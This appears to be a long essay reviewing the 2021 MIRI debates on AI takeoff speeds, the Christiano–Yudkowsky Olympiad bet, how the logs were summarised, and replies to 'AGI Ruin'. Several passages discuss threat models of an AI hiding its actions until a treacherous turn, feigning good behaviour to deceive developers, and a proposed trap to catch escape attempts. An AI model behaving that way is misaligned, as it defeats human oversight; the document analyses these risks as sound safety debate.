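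Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. A commenter who was probably Christiano later raised the figure to 40 or 50 per cent under the post about GDP, but put nearly all of that probability on cases close to the boundary between fast and slow. If that is right, whether people call the takeoff fast or slow may depend on how they measure output.

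### Why a weaker system should come first

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful. If a company can raise enough money to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much, trained a less powerful system that still transformed the world, and made enormous profits. When many developers look for such opportunities, they find the easy improvements early, which makes it hard for a newcomer to get far ahead in one step.

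The argument depends on how crowded the field is. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that suddenly surpassed earlier Go programs. Christiano thought the jump happened because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had set the records. In the next log, with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said progress was fast because there had been very little earlier investment. He expected AI to be a more crowded field by the time it became dangerous. He put spending on AI research in 2021 at roughly $10 billion a year, and guessed that it would reach something like trillions.

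He reasoned in the same way about AI that improves AI. At some point, people working with AI will make progress twice as fast as people alone. The next doubling of speed might take six months and the one after that three. This is close to the series of shrinking intervals in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument. Christiano accepted that progress could become explosive, but he denied that this would happen without a slower buildup first. He thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and asked why that would happen only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds. He argued that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month and would have taken off first.

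Yudkowsky replied that this assumes developers know where to look. Somebody might spend $1 billion on the research path that leads to AGI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it, even if the industry is spending trillions on other kinds of AI. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane while far more money went into other forms of transport. He accepted that many companies might already be following the right path, though he expected everyone to die in that case too. Language models have since attracted the kind of competition Christiano described. That helps Christiano's argument if the first dangerous system is a language model, but much less if it comes from a neglected method.

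### When a small change makes a large difference

Yudkowsky also denied that a slightly worse system has slightly smaller effects. His clearest example was a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms that release more neutrons. Suppose a pile starts with a million neutrons, and each one leads on average to 0.999 neutrons in the next generation. After 10,000 generations, about 45 are left. If a small change in the design raises that average to 1.001, there are about 22 billion after the same number of generations, and the number is still growing.

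A treacherous turn also has a threshold, because an AI will wait to act until it can hide everything it is doing. A weaker AI that can hide only 95 per cent will exist first, perhaps by two hours, but it will wait, so nobody will see a milder version of the disaster.

Yudkowsky's main historical example was human evolution. He said chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that people have but less than a tenth of the effect on their surroundings. Christiano had replied in 2018 that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and the ability to do science was more or less a side effect, so it could improve suddenly. He argued that AI developers will work directly on making systems useful, and things engineers work on directly tend to improve steadily.

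Yudkowsky thought this explained away the only example we have. He argued that evolution can add only a few genes at a time, so if people gained so many abilities at once, there must be small changes to a mind that make it far more general. AI researchers might come across one, whatever they are trying to optimise. He conceded that gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments, might follow a smoother path than evolution did. The human case therefore shows that such a jump is possible, but it doesn't settle the dispute over whether developers will find one before weaker systems have changed the economy.

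A commenter on the second log compared Yudkowsky's idea of AGI to a locomotive with a missing part, which moves only as fast as people can push it until somebody fits the part. Another replied that the first steam engines were inefficient pumps, and that it took a long series of improvements before an engine could move its own weight. A third, speaking for Yudkowsky, said that later nuclear bombs were also much better than the first ones, but the first ones still destroyed cities. All three may be right about their examples, but how much a first version can do depends on the technology, and we can't tell from these examples which kind AGI is.

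Bensinger made the same point more abstractly at the start of the log of 22–24 September. He argued that it is a fact about the world whether there is an undiscovered algorithm that can do science as well as people without huge amounts of computing power. He couldn't see why a general tendency for innovations to have small effects should bear on it. One possible answer is that the tendency reflects how often such algorithms have turned up in other fields, which is some evidence, though weak.

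Christiano told another reader that his own models also contained a sharp transition. He expected AI's efficiency to double about every year while people did the research, then in about six months once AI did most of the work, and then in less and less time. The neutron example alone therefore does not refute him. Yudkowsky also needed a reason to think that AI would cross the threshold much faster, and he relied mainly on the human case for that.

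### Smooth graphs and surprising abilities

In the comments under the first log, readers argued about what a smooth trend can predict. One posted a graph of perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word. GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend, so the reader suggested that good marketing might explain the excitement. The reader withdrew the word "marketing" after Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity score. Gwern said the surprise was that making a model bigger had kept working, when nearly everyone who dismissed the approach had expected it to stop.

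Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern and asked what it meant to expect gradual progress on the important questions when nobody knew how the smooth graphs related to them. Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was willing to forecast revenue, jobs and scores on any existing test, and invited Yudkowsky to propose a better measure. Yudkowsky replied that people wanted to know when humans would land on the Moon, and that they could not have learned this from a smooth graph of brain size over the last million years. Christiano's demand was reasonable, but so was Yudkowsky's objection, because a forecast of perplexity is useful only to someone who knows which abilities come with each score, and researchers often find that out afterwards.

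Relying on memory also caused problems. In the second log, Yudkowsky recalled that expert forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20 per cent chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A reader checked the records and found that one forecasting site had given it 65 per cent the day before the match, and another 64 per cent. Someone else pointed out that in 2014 Nick Bostrom had thought a program might need another decade to beat the world champion. So AlphaGo probably was a surprise, but mostly compared with what forecasters expected before they saw it beat a professional.

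Shulman followed up on trend lines and AI's economic effects in a separate log, according to *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. The last log between the two main opponents, Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), opens with Yudkowsky offering a small piece of evidence for Christiano's view. Two weeks later he offered a much larger piece of evidence against it, a report that a system called EfficientZero had learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. He thought the report, if true, falsified Christiano's view of the part of AI research closest to AGI.

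A side exchange concerned "biological anchors", Cotra's method of forecasting when AI will arrive. It estimates how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to a brain, and when developers will be able to afford that much. For example, if they needed a million times as much computing power as they can afford now, and the amount they could afford doubled every year, they would have enough in about 20 years. Yudkowsky replied with a fictional dialogue, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works", which argues that such methods are useless for predicting when AGI will come. This fits his view in 2008 that the right program might run on a desktop computer. If a new idea can cut the computing power needed by a factor of a thousand, the brain's requirements are a poor guide to the date.

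Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, published a reply that December. He argued that similar forecasts made decades earlier by the roboticist Hans Moravec looked good in hindsight. He also said that Cotra's report did not assume AGI would come from current methods, and that it gave a soft upper limit on how long AGI might take rather than a best guess at the date. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, because a new idea that makes AGI easier to build would only make it arrive sooner. But an upper limit is less useful to anyone who wants to know how soon AGI could arrive.

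### Looking for something to bet on

Yudkowsky had said that events repeatedly surprised people with views like Christiano's. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky should then be able to say in advance what would surprise them, and offered to bet on any question about AI, science or technology. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to find a bet because both men would extend current trends in the short run. In his story, things go on as usual until the world suddenly ends, while in Christiano's they change smoothly until the end.

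They tried to set up a bet on Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Christiano expected its value to rise quickly to under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said that it might stagnate for five years or leap massively in two, and that he might be talked into betting on "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted to bet only on whether the value would jump, because a product failing to earn money wouldn't surprise him more than it surprised Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky worried that competition could keep a company's income low even if its product was very useful. Neither found a way to score the bet.

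Christiano also predicted that Nvidia would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI, because rivals would erode the large profit it made on each chip. Nvidia's later boom suggests he was wrong. But Yudkowsky had said he had no competing prediction, so the outcome doesn't count in Yudkowsky's favour.

Economic growth looked like a more promising subject for a bet. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 per cent in some year before any catastrophe. This was possible under Yudkowsky's model, but he agreed that it would sound much more like Christiano's future than his own. But Yudkowsky could win such a bet only when the world was about to end. He also listed things he thought more likely on Christiano's view, such as ordinary programmers who earn $10 million a year and a single AI model that costs $10 trillion to train. Christiano didn't expect the first,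 and expected the second only after people had already faced the danger from misaligned AI.

### The Olympiad bet

They finally found a disagreement in the comments, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. A gold medal usually requires solving about five of its six problems. Christiano first gave an AI a 1 per cent chance of winning gold by 2024, and less than 4 per cent by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky saw a forecast of about 8 per cent by 2025 on a forecasting site, and said his own figure was at least 16 per cent. Christiano then looked through old exams, found that four correct answers were enough for gold more often than he had remembered, and doubled his estimate to 8 per cent.

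Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The first claim was that, in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, an AI built before that year's Olympiad would be able to win gold at it under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16. The second claim was that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, which Christiano put below 4 per cent. The hardest problem meant problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it meant problem 3. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the second claim.

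They were betting for credibility, not money. Yudkowsky would get one bit of credit if an AI won gold, because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1

If there was no gold medal, Christiano would get log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. A reader who had trusted them equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, and Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky without one. Christiano added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so readers might reasonably change their minds less than this.

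He also said that if he lost the bet, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. But he warned that the bet hardly tested their main disagreement. Few people had invested in automated theorem-proving, so there was little trend to extrapolate, and the field was not crowded enough to expect steady progress.

A public prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, was to pay out if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Although the terms were in writing, traders argued about whether a newer model could qualify by winning gold on the previous year's exam. The deadline also caused confusion because both men had mentioned the end of 2025 in the original thread. Christiano clarified on the market's page that those remarks came before he had looked at the problems, and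 that his 8 per cent applied to the later definition.

An AI reached silver standard in 2024, which earned Yudkowsky nothing under Christiano's terms. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both reported gold-medal results. One reader at first thought OpenAI's announcement did not yet meet the terms, but the market later resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation. The bet covered only the four contests up to 2025, so results from the 2026 Olympiad can't affect it.

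Yudkowsky won, but on the last of the four exams, and he too may have thought the event unlikely when he gave it "at least 16" per cent. The result is decent evidence that Christiano was too confident about what AI could not do. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI will pass suddenly from modest effects to the end of the world. On that question, the progress of programming tools favours Christiano, though Yudkowsky had also allowed for much better coding tools. Christiano said in the first log that there would be poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and that they would speed up programming a great deal before any catastrophe.

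In 2025 Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI, turned the logs into a podcast with AI voices and listened to them again. He thought the participants had been very prescient. He was unsure whether Christiano or Yudkowsky had been more right, especially about the economy, and expected better evidence within a year or two.

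## How the 2021 conversations were summarised

When Yudkowsky looked back at the first log in November 2021, he thought summaries would plausibly be one of the main ways such a sprawling dialogue spread. He had already seen some summaries go wrong, and his requests further down in the text had not helped. So he put a new request at the top of the Ngo and Yudkowsky log, before the first message.

Yudkowsky asked writers to stop calling anything his main idea, key point or primary argument, and he gave five sample rewrites. One changes "Eliezer's main reply is..." to "Eliezer replied that...". This removes a guess about what he considers most important, which he said was often wrong in such summaries, and leaves a claim that anyone can check against the log.

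His reason was that he chooses arguments to suit the person he is talking to. He once spent much of his time arguing that superintelligence was possible, or that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. By 2021 the people around Open Philanthropy were stuck on other points, so he talked about those. He told Ngo that if LeCun had been running effective altruism, he would have been explaining different things.

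The request makes summaries more accurate, but readers also need to know how much an argument matters to the speaker's conclusion. Suppose somebody finds a flaw in the comparison between red and blue cars. They can't tell from "Yudkowsky replied that..." whether he would change his conclusion or just pick another example. When Yudkowsky asked Shah to remove "main argument" from a draft summary, Shah agreed but asked what role the argument played, according to the emails printed in Shah and Yudkowsky. It might be one of several fairly independent reasons for pessimism, in which case refuting it would change almost nothing. It might be the main reason after all, with emphases chosen for Ngo. Or Yudkowsky might hardly ever think about it, and it had somehow become the topic. Shah said that knowing this would help him follow the discussion, and would probably help his readers too. The emails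 in the log include no answer.

Soares had partly answered the question in September. He wrote that consequentialism wasn't especially central for Yudkowsky, who saw it as obvious background, and that the conversation kept returning to it because many effective altruists disagreed. But even if a premise seems obvious to someone, his conclusion can still depend on it. Shah was therefore right to ask what would happen if the argument failed, which is more useful than asking whether it was the main one.

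### The participants' own summaries

Ngo wrote a summary after each of the first two sessions, on 8 and 10 September. Passages headed "Eliezer, summarized by Richard" alternate with passages headed "Richard, summarized by Richard", so readers can see whose view each passage describes and who is describing it. Similarly, when Ngo asked whether he could summarise the discussion for some people outside it, Soares thought he should mark his summaries as summaries and not imply that Yudkowsky had endorsed them. Yudkowsky agreed, though he was a little worried about the summariser's biases.

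Ngo revised one sentence about Yudkowsky's pessimism twice. He first wrote that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", and Yudkowsky objected that this amounted to lying down and dying. Ngo then tried "will be very far from adequate", but this still made failure sound unavoidable, when Yudkowsky was describing where people's present choices led. Yudkowsky accepted the sentence after Ngo added "on our current trajectory".

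In the next summary, Yudkowsky changed "the core concept" to "a core concept". He asked why Ngo so often assumed that anything Yudkowsky happened to mention was "the Key Thing", and suggested two unflattering explanations. One was that the habit makes MIRI look like a group of eccentrics obsessed with one idea. The other was that it lets the summariser feel he is politely hearing out an enthusiast, when the summariser may be the one who is stuck.

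Ngo gave good reasons for what he had emphasised. Yudkowsky had said he finally understood optimisation because of an unpublished time-travel story, so Ngo had emphasised a similar thought experiment. Consequentialism had also come up throughout the first debate. Most readers of a transcript would emphasise the same things. But people in a debate spend most of their time on what they disagree about, so the time they spend on a subject is a poor guide to how much it matters to either of them.

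Cutting text caused trouble too. Ngo kept Yudkowsky's remark that he wasn't sure he could explain how he knew something, but left out the long explanation he then attempted. Yudkowsky pointed out that the remark alone gave a false picture of how hard he would try, and Ngo deleted the remark.

Soares's notes of 12 September cover much less ground. He focused on one argument, about plans and consequentialism, and restated it until he was satisfied with the wording. He labelled his guesses about what each man thought, invited Yudkowsky to correct him, and asked Ngo to put the argument in his own words to check that he had understood it. Yudkowsky's position was that developers wouldn't get certain safety properties by default and weren't on course to have time to work them out. Soares thought it was quite reasonable for Ngo to shorten this to "you can't" in a summary, but added that the distinction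 becomes important to anyone who accepts the rest of the case.

### Summaries for people who weren't there

MIRI's index page, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, has the widest coverage. It lists twelve logs, Yudkowsky's dialogue about forecasting, Karnofsky's reply and two earlier discussions, and gives most of them one to three bullet points. It also links to copies on several sites. Some bullets give section numbers, so a reader looking for Yudkowsky's criticism of how effective altruists reason can go straight to section 5.3.

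The index is less reliable as a guide to the arguments. Its bullets on the first log describe Yudkowsky's case and quote Soares's laser analogy at length, but include none of Ngo's replies. Its bullets on the second log mention Yudkowsky's prediction that governments will handle AI badly, but leave out Ngo's objection. The later entries on Christiano and Karnofsky are more balanced.

Shah wrote his summary for the Alignment Newsletter, in which he summarised new research and gave his own opinion of it. On 6 November 2021 he sent a draft to Yudkowsky and Ngo to check, and remarked that conversations are much harder to summarise accurately than posts or papers. He rearranged the debate into a four-step argument from Yudkowsky, five points from Ngo, and Yudkowsky's answers to those points. He put his own view in a separate section so readers could distinguish it from the summary.

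Yudkowsky's request at the top of the first log has the same date. In the log, Shah's email is timestamped 7:06, the request 8:32, and Yudkowsky's first reply to Shah 9:56. If all three times are in the same time zone, the draft was probably one of the attempts that prompted the request.

Yudkowsky also objected to Shah's statement that people should expect catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals towards which plans are aimed". He said he didn't think about the problem that way and didn't want to rule out every other kind of solution, but he was willing to accept that people should expect catastrophe by default. Shah asked whether to change an earlier sentence about goals too, since the argument seemed to need something like it. A revised summary later appeared in the newsletter.

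Scott Alexander reached a different audience through his blog, Astral Codex Ten. *Practically-a-book review* (Alexander, 2022), published on 18 January, covers Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo, and a recording followed the next day on the SSC Podcast (2022). Alexander starts by explaining that AI safety was once the preoccupation of a few eccentrics and now has teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, then introduces Yudkowsky as one of the original eccentrics, who is "having none of this". Ngo, Soares and Shah gave no such background because they were writing for each other or for people already in the field. Alexander also wrote a second essay, on Yudkowsky's dispute with Christiano about takeoff.

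An online bibliography has an abstract of Alexander's essay on Ngo, itself a summary, and the abstract is marked as AI-generated. According to the abstract, Yudkowsky fears that people will accidentally create a "malevolent AI", but in the log he had used the mindless time machine to describe a danger without malice. The abstract also describes Ngo as favouring "tool AIs", a term he doesn't use in the first log. Someone who has read only the abstract would probably picture Yudkowsky trying to get rid of an evil machine.

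### One exchange in three versions

On 5 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky spent about eight minutes discussing whether an AI could save the world by doing alignment research faster than people. Ngo thought this might be fairly safe because the AI would be solving intellectual problems instead of trying to achieve things in the world. Yudkowsky replied that it would be even more dangerous than designing nanomachines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He said every output affects the world, whatever the programmers call the task. He expected a workable solution to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects it didn't need. Ngo answered that he didn't find it implausible that people could build systems that understood the world much better than humans do but were much less agentic.

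In his summary, Ngo kept the proposal and his reason for it. He strengthened his claim from "it doesn't seem implausible" to "it is likely", though he had already moved in that direction before the session ended. He left out nanomachines, AI code and psychology, so readers can't see why Yudkowsky thought alignment research was an especially bad choice.

Ngo also changed the wording of Yudkowsky's reply slightly, which turned a condition into a general rule. Yudkowsky had said that an intellectual problem is dangerous *when* solving it requires a powerful mind to think about subjects that make dangerous strategies easy to find. In Ngo's version, solving intellectual problems requires such a mind. Yudkowsky objected that intellectual problems weren't special. He wrote that learning to chip flint axes could lead by default to taking over the world if the learner picked up the skill in a very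 general way.

Shah kept the proposal too, but he changed the reason for rejecting it. Shah's draft has Yudkowsky call it "plausible, but seems unlikely", because systems built from shallow heuristics probably won't become good enough to do alignment research better than people. Yudkowsky answered that it was "just not plausible". He thought that the work itself would make such a system dangerous, however the system did it, and that any training able to produce such a system had already gone too far.

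Shah explained that he had taken the word from Yudkowsky, who had once listed a similar idea "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles". Shah granted that a plausible miracle is still a miracle. Yudkowsky's remark was also about a system that designs nanomachines from shallow patterns without learning about people, and he had said three days earlier that alignment research was more dangerous than designing nanomachines. So Shah had applied Yudkowsky's faint hope for one proposal to another that Yudkowsky liked much less. Shah offered a new sentence: AI that helps enough with alignment research to make a difference is almost certainly already dangerous.

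Ngo also objected to the draft. He had been talking about any system without both the intelligence and the agency to destroy the world, including general systems that just answer questions, and not only "narrow" AI. Shah had also suggested that narrow systems couldn't destroy the world because people wouldn't carry out plans to do so. Ngo disagreed because he thought plenty of people would.

MIRI's index barely covers the exchange. One bullet lists pivotal acts as a topic the two men discussed. Another gives Yudkowsky's general conclusion that every pivotal act he thinks could work needs a powerful search for high-scoring plans, and that such a search is very dangerous by default. The wording is careful, but it leaves out the proposal about alignment research and Ngo's reason for making it. The page doesn't record any objection from Ngo, and he may have had none to such a short description.

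Ngo's summary of this exchange is the best of the three. It includes both sides, and Yudkowsky's corrections appear next to it in the log. Shah's draft is easier to follow but contained the most serious mistake, which he found only because he asked Ngo and Yudkowsky to check it. Few people who summarise a debate can count on the participants to check their work.

### Rice's unfinished table

On his personal wiki, Issa Rice began a table of the logs on a page also called *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. It has columns for a summary, his own thoughts and further reading. He listed three logs and filled in two. The further-reading column has a single entry, "ASML", the company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

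Rice's row on the second log gives much more detail than the index. He divides the conversation into five topics and usually reports both sides. On governments, he notes that Yudkowsky cited COVID and the subprime mortgage crisis as evidence of incompetence, and that Ngo thought Yudkowsky was picking bad examples. Rice found the log frustrating because too much of it was about how to argue. He also thought Ngo seldom stated his own opinions, which made it hard to see where his questions were leading. He liked Soares's moderation and wished there had been more of it.

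Rice had hoped that the document of 25 September, in which Ngo stated his opinions at length, would make a clear case for optimism. He found "a meandering sequence of points" that mostly had no obvious connection to optimism. He reached the end without knowing what the case was, and had to skip around the post several more times to put one together. He was not sure he had succeeded.

Rice's reconstruction of Ngo's optimism starts with the difference between training an AI on bounded tasks and training it to behave open-endedly in a rich environment. Ngo thought the second was the dangerous kind, but also much harder to get working. In this account, that difficulty leaves time for narrower systems to improve and produce obvious cases of misalignment, which frighten the United States and China into working together and stopping everyone else. Ngo thought stopping other countries would take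 about as much political competence as banning chemical and biological weapons, and that governments were that competent. Rice inferred how these steps connect. If Rice was right, Ngo's optimism depends heavily on politics, which Ngo had mostly avoided discussing in the first two sessions.

The document's origin probably explains some of the trouble. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (Ngo and Yudkowsky), Ngo presents his forecast for theorem-proving and science as one that Yudkowsky seems not to share, and Yudkowsky objects that he has no problem with the theorem-proving. Ngo was organising his case around his disagreements with one reader, who didn't recognise all of them. Someone looking for a general argument had to work out both what Ngo believed and what he was answering.

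### Questions and recordings

The open discussion thread after the last log, also called *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, was a place for readers to ask questions and point out excerpts or comments that deserved more attention. Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Soares and Shah all wanted to take questions, most likely on 2 March 2022. The thread could have helped readers find the best parts of the series, but the LessWrong copy lists 199 comments and would benefit from a summary too.

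The commenter Vaniver quoted Ngo's earlier suggestion that people should probably stop debating Yudkowsky and try to see the world as he does, until they could reach his conclusions themselves and find better ways to explain them. This is close to a request for distillation. Vaniver asked why the others often seemed to say things that were merely "not absurd" instead of saying what they expected to happen. Christiano attributed this partly to differences in how they reasoned, but more to differences in how they communicated.

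Shah gave an example from his own side of the logs. He might say that people with an unlimited ability to inspect an AI could understand it completely and rebuild it to be safe. He didn't expect anyone to have that ability, and only wanted to show that powerful enough oversight would solve the problem. A summariser who followed Yudkowsky's advice and wrote "Shah said that..." would report this correctly, but readers might still mistake it for a forecast.

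Soares worried that people who discuss the future piece by piece can combine pieces that don't fit together. For example, showing that 14 is even and 7 is odd does not show that one number can be both. He asked anyone with a hopeful future in mind to describe it in full detail. Shah thought he had already given a fairly concrete answer every time someone asked for one.

The index links to audio versions of most of the logs. A recording is easier to fit into a day than a long web page, but it doesn't select or reorganise the material. A single voice makes it hard to tell who is talking in a chat with several speakers. A reader of the first log asked the Nonlinear Library, a service that turns forum posts into computer-read audio, to use a different voice for each person. Barnett's podcast did this in September 2025, because he liked listening to audio and thought there was no good version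 of the conversations. His listeners can tell Ngo from Yudkowsky, but they can't see the colours that separate the chat from documents and later comments.

| Author | Form | Coverage | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo, in Ngo and Yudkowsky | Alternating statements of both views | First two sessions | 8 and 10 September 2021 |
| Soares, in Ngo and Yudkowsky | Notes on one argument | Mainly consequentialism | 12 September 2021 |
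| Shah, in Shah and Yudkowsky | Newsletter summary with opinion | Ngo's debate with Yudkowsky | Draft of 6 November 2021 |
| Alexander | Two essays for general readers | Debates with Ngo and Christiano | First essay 18 January 2022 |
| MIRI, in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* | Index with bullet points | Whole series | Undated |
| Rice, in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* | Wiki table with comments | Two logs, a third left blank | Undated |
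| Readers and participants, in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* | Question thread | Any part of the series | Around 2 March 2022 |
| Barnett | Podcast with AI voices | The conversations, read aloud | September 2025 |

### Alexander joins the conversation

"Alexander and Yudkowsky" is a lightly edited transcript of a text chat that followed up on the 2021 series. Alexander brought a list of questions for Yudkowsky, and both men could edit the log before its release.

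He could now check his interpretations with Yudkowsky. He mentioned a post of his that built on something Yudkowsky had said in an earlier dialogue, and admitted he wasn't sure Yudkowsky would endorse his reading. Yudkowsky said he agreed with the post.

Alexander could also ask how much a point mattered. He began with children, who may learn from punishment either not to steal or not to get caught. He took Yudkowsky to believe that AIs would learn only the second lesson, and asked whether this was possible or nearly certain. Yudkowsky answered that everything Alexander had described would go wrong at once, along with several other things, and that getting one or even three of them right would not be enough. Shah had wanted this sort of answer for his newsletter.

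Yudkowsky argued that children learn morality with the help of inborn machinery, and he used the size of the genome to estimate how much there could be. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. If 90 per cent of that is junk and a tenth of the rest concerns the brain's wiring, about 7.5 megabytes remain. Those instructions evolved slowly, through selection among random copying errors. Developers train an AI by directly adjusting a far larger network, so he saw no reason to expect the same lessons to produce the same morals.

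Alexander asked why someone couldn't copy the brain's structure, give it a child's experiences and get a child's morals. After a few more messages he found his mistake. In people, evolution and childhood learning happen at different times and work in different ways, while in AI a single training process does both jobs. He said he would have to review all his thoughts on the subject. After an hour's break, he warned that some of his remaining questions probably contained the same mistake.

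## Replies beneath Yudkowsky's 2022 list and 2025 book

Alexander found his mistake in a few messages because Yudkowsky was there to answer him. Most people who disagreed with Yudkowsky had to comment on a finished text and hope for a reply. Yudkowsky set out his case in a numbered list in 2022 and, with Soares, in a book in 2025. Christiano published his objections to the list in a separate post, but many other objections, and many of the answers to Christiano, exist only as comments.

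### A rant and the short index that replaced it

In November 2021, before Yudkowsky's 2022 list, MIRI released *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a lightly edited chat from that September. Yudkowsky took questions from invited, anonymous participants. One asked how he would reallocate the researchers in the group if he were dictator. He said his first thought was "I don't know", and added that the situation looked incredibly grim.

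A commenter called adamShimi replied with what he labelled a rant. He was annoyed that Yudkowsky dismissed nearly all other alignment work when MIRI's own research was, in his view, only very indirectly related to the problem. He defended prosaic alignment, the attempt to align systems built with roughly today's machine learning methods. He claimed that hardly anyone outside MIRI thought this was impossible and that nobody had given a good argument that it was.

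Several replies pointed out that Yudkowsky thought success very unlikely, not impossible. One commenter compared him to someone studying ageing whose new colleagues keep proposing radiotherapy for cancer. Vaniver imagined people trying to build a bridge to the Moon. A stronger metal would let them build a taller tower and feel they were making progress, but no metal would do because the Moon moves. Ben Pace asked adamShimi to describe how prosaic work might lead to success. adamShimi first thought this was the wrong question, but later said he was glad he had posted his rant because the exchange had made him consider it.

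The most precise reply came from a commenter who offered to bet on the disagreement. He predicted that a typical person at MIRI would find almost any experimental result less informative about alignment than he would, and usually so much less that the experiment wasn't worth doing. He expected them to agree about a few experiments. His prediction is narrower than adamShimi's charge that MIRI had contempt for experiments, and people could check it by picking some experiments and asking both sides.

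Richard Ngo persuaded adamShimi to apologise for the tone of his rant. The apology ends with links to comments that adamShimi thought discussed the same issues better, and a note at the top of the rant now directs readers to the apology. The links are useful, particularly because the thread also contains a long discussion of whether to pay the mathematician Terence Tao $10 million to work on alignment. But adamShimi chose them while regretting what he had written. A later commenter called the apology "an unhealthy obeisance" and thought adamShimi's anger had been a reasonable reaction to how Yudkowsky treats people who disagree with him. Readers who follow the note will find the better arguments, but they may not learn how angry some researchers were, or why.

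### A list that critics could cite by number

Seven months later, Yudkowsky (2022) collected his reasons for pessimism in *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that after failing several times to organise them well, he was giving up and publishing a poorly organised list of rants. The page lists a 36-minute reading time and 713 comments.

The preamble answers some of the comments on the chat. Yudkowsky says he isn't asking for proof of safety or for an AI with perfect values. He would accept a powerful AGI that did something large enough to prevent later disasters and had less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also denies that alignment is impossible in principle. He expects it to have simple solutions, but doesn't expect people to find them in time. He compares these solutions to max(*x*, 0), a simple function that worked better in neural networks than the complicated and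 fragile sigmoid researchers had used for decades.

Because the points are numbered, critics can say which one they reject, and a reader can search for replies to "lethality 10" without knowing who wrote them. In one thread, commenters discussed whether other people had already published the same points. One largely accepted the comparison with earlier work for points 14 and 15 but thought it failed for 32, which is about imitating human text. The same argument about the 2021 logs would have taken longer to make.

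### The first critical try

Point 3 is that developers must get alignment right the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody would survive that failure to learn from it. Yudkowsky thought people would find out what works within a century if they could go back four years after every such failure and try again. He also thought they would have little time, because about two years after one developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well.

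How bad this is depends on how many problems show up early. Suppose ten separate things must go right and developers have a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right without practice. The chance that all ten go right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If practice on weaker systems exposes half of the failures in time to fix them, the chance for each rises to 95 per cent and the overall chance to about 60 per cent. If it exposes nine in ten, the overall chance is about 90 per cent.

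Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect something nearer to half. At some level of ability, an AI may start behaving well in order to deceive its developers. If this problem appears about as early as the average one, around half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after it, when the AI may already be hiding things. He offers this as a guess from ignorance, and it doesn't follow that the later problems are the ones developers will fail to foresee.

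Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". In a comment under that post, a mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment compared Christiano's objections with a list he had already written privately. Both he and Christiano objected that talk of a first critical try plays down how much people can learn from tries that aren't critical. Both also argued that AIs may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch the deception and improve their methods.

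Christiano raised another objection, which the student hadn't thought of. He argued that Yudkowsky's stories often feature an AI far cleverer than it needs to be to kill everyone, but that people should worry about the first system that could try. Either that system will be much weaker than the one in the story, he said, or people will already have aligned systems of similar strength to help them. The student disagreed with both men about when alignment failures would start to matter. He thought companies might have to solve some alignment problems just to sell their products, since nobody can use a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things.

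These are good reasons to raise the numbers in the calculation, but they are weaker against point 12, where Yudkowsky warns that a problem developers have suppressed in a weak system may come back in a strong one. He had described one such case, the treacherous turn, to Tallinn.

Noosphere89 (2024), in *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"*, proposed a way to get more practice. Developers could train an AI on artificial data about a world slightly different from ours and include traps, such as a software flaw that people have already fixed in the real world. The AI can't tell the test from the real thing, and if it tries to use the flaw to escape, it gives itself away.

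The idea would help if it worked, because developers could watch a capable system attempt a takeover without letting it succeed. But the passage Noosphere89 quotes in support assumes the AI has not trained on human data. Yudkowsky had already noted in point 10 that developers train systems on terabytes of internet text, and such a system may know enough about the world to notice the differences. Developers would also need to be sure they had set the right traps.

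### Whether good behaviour carries over

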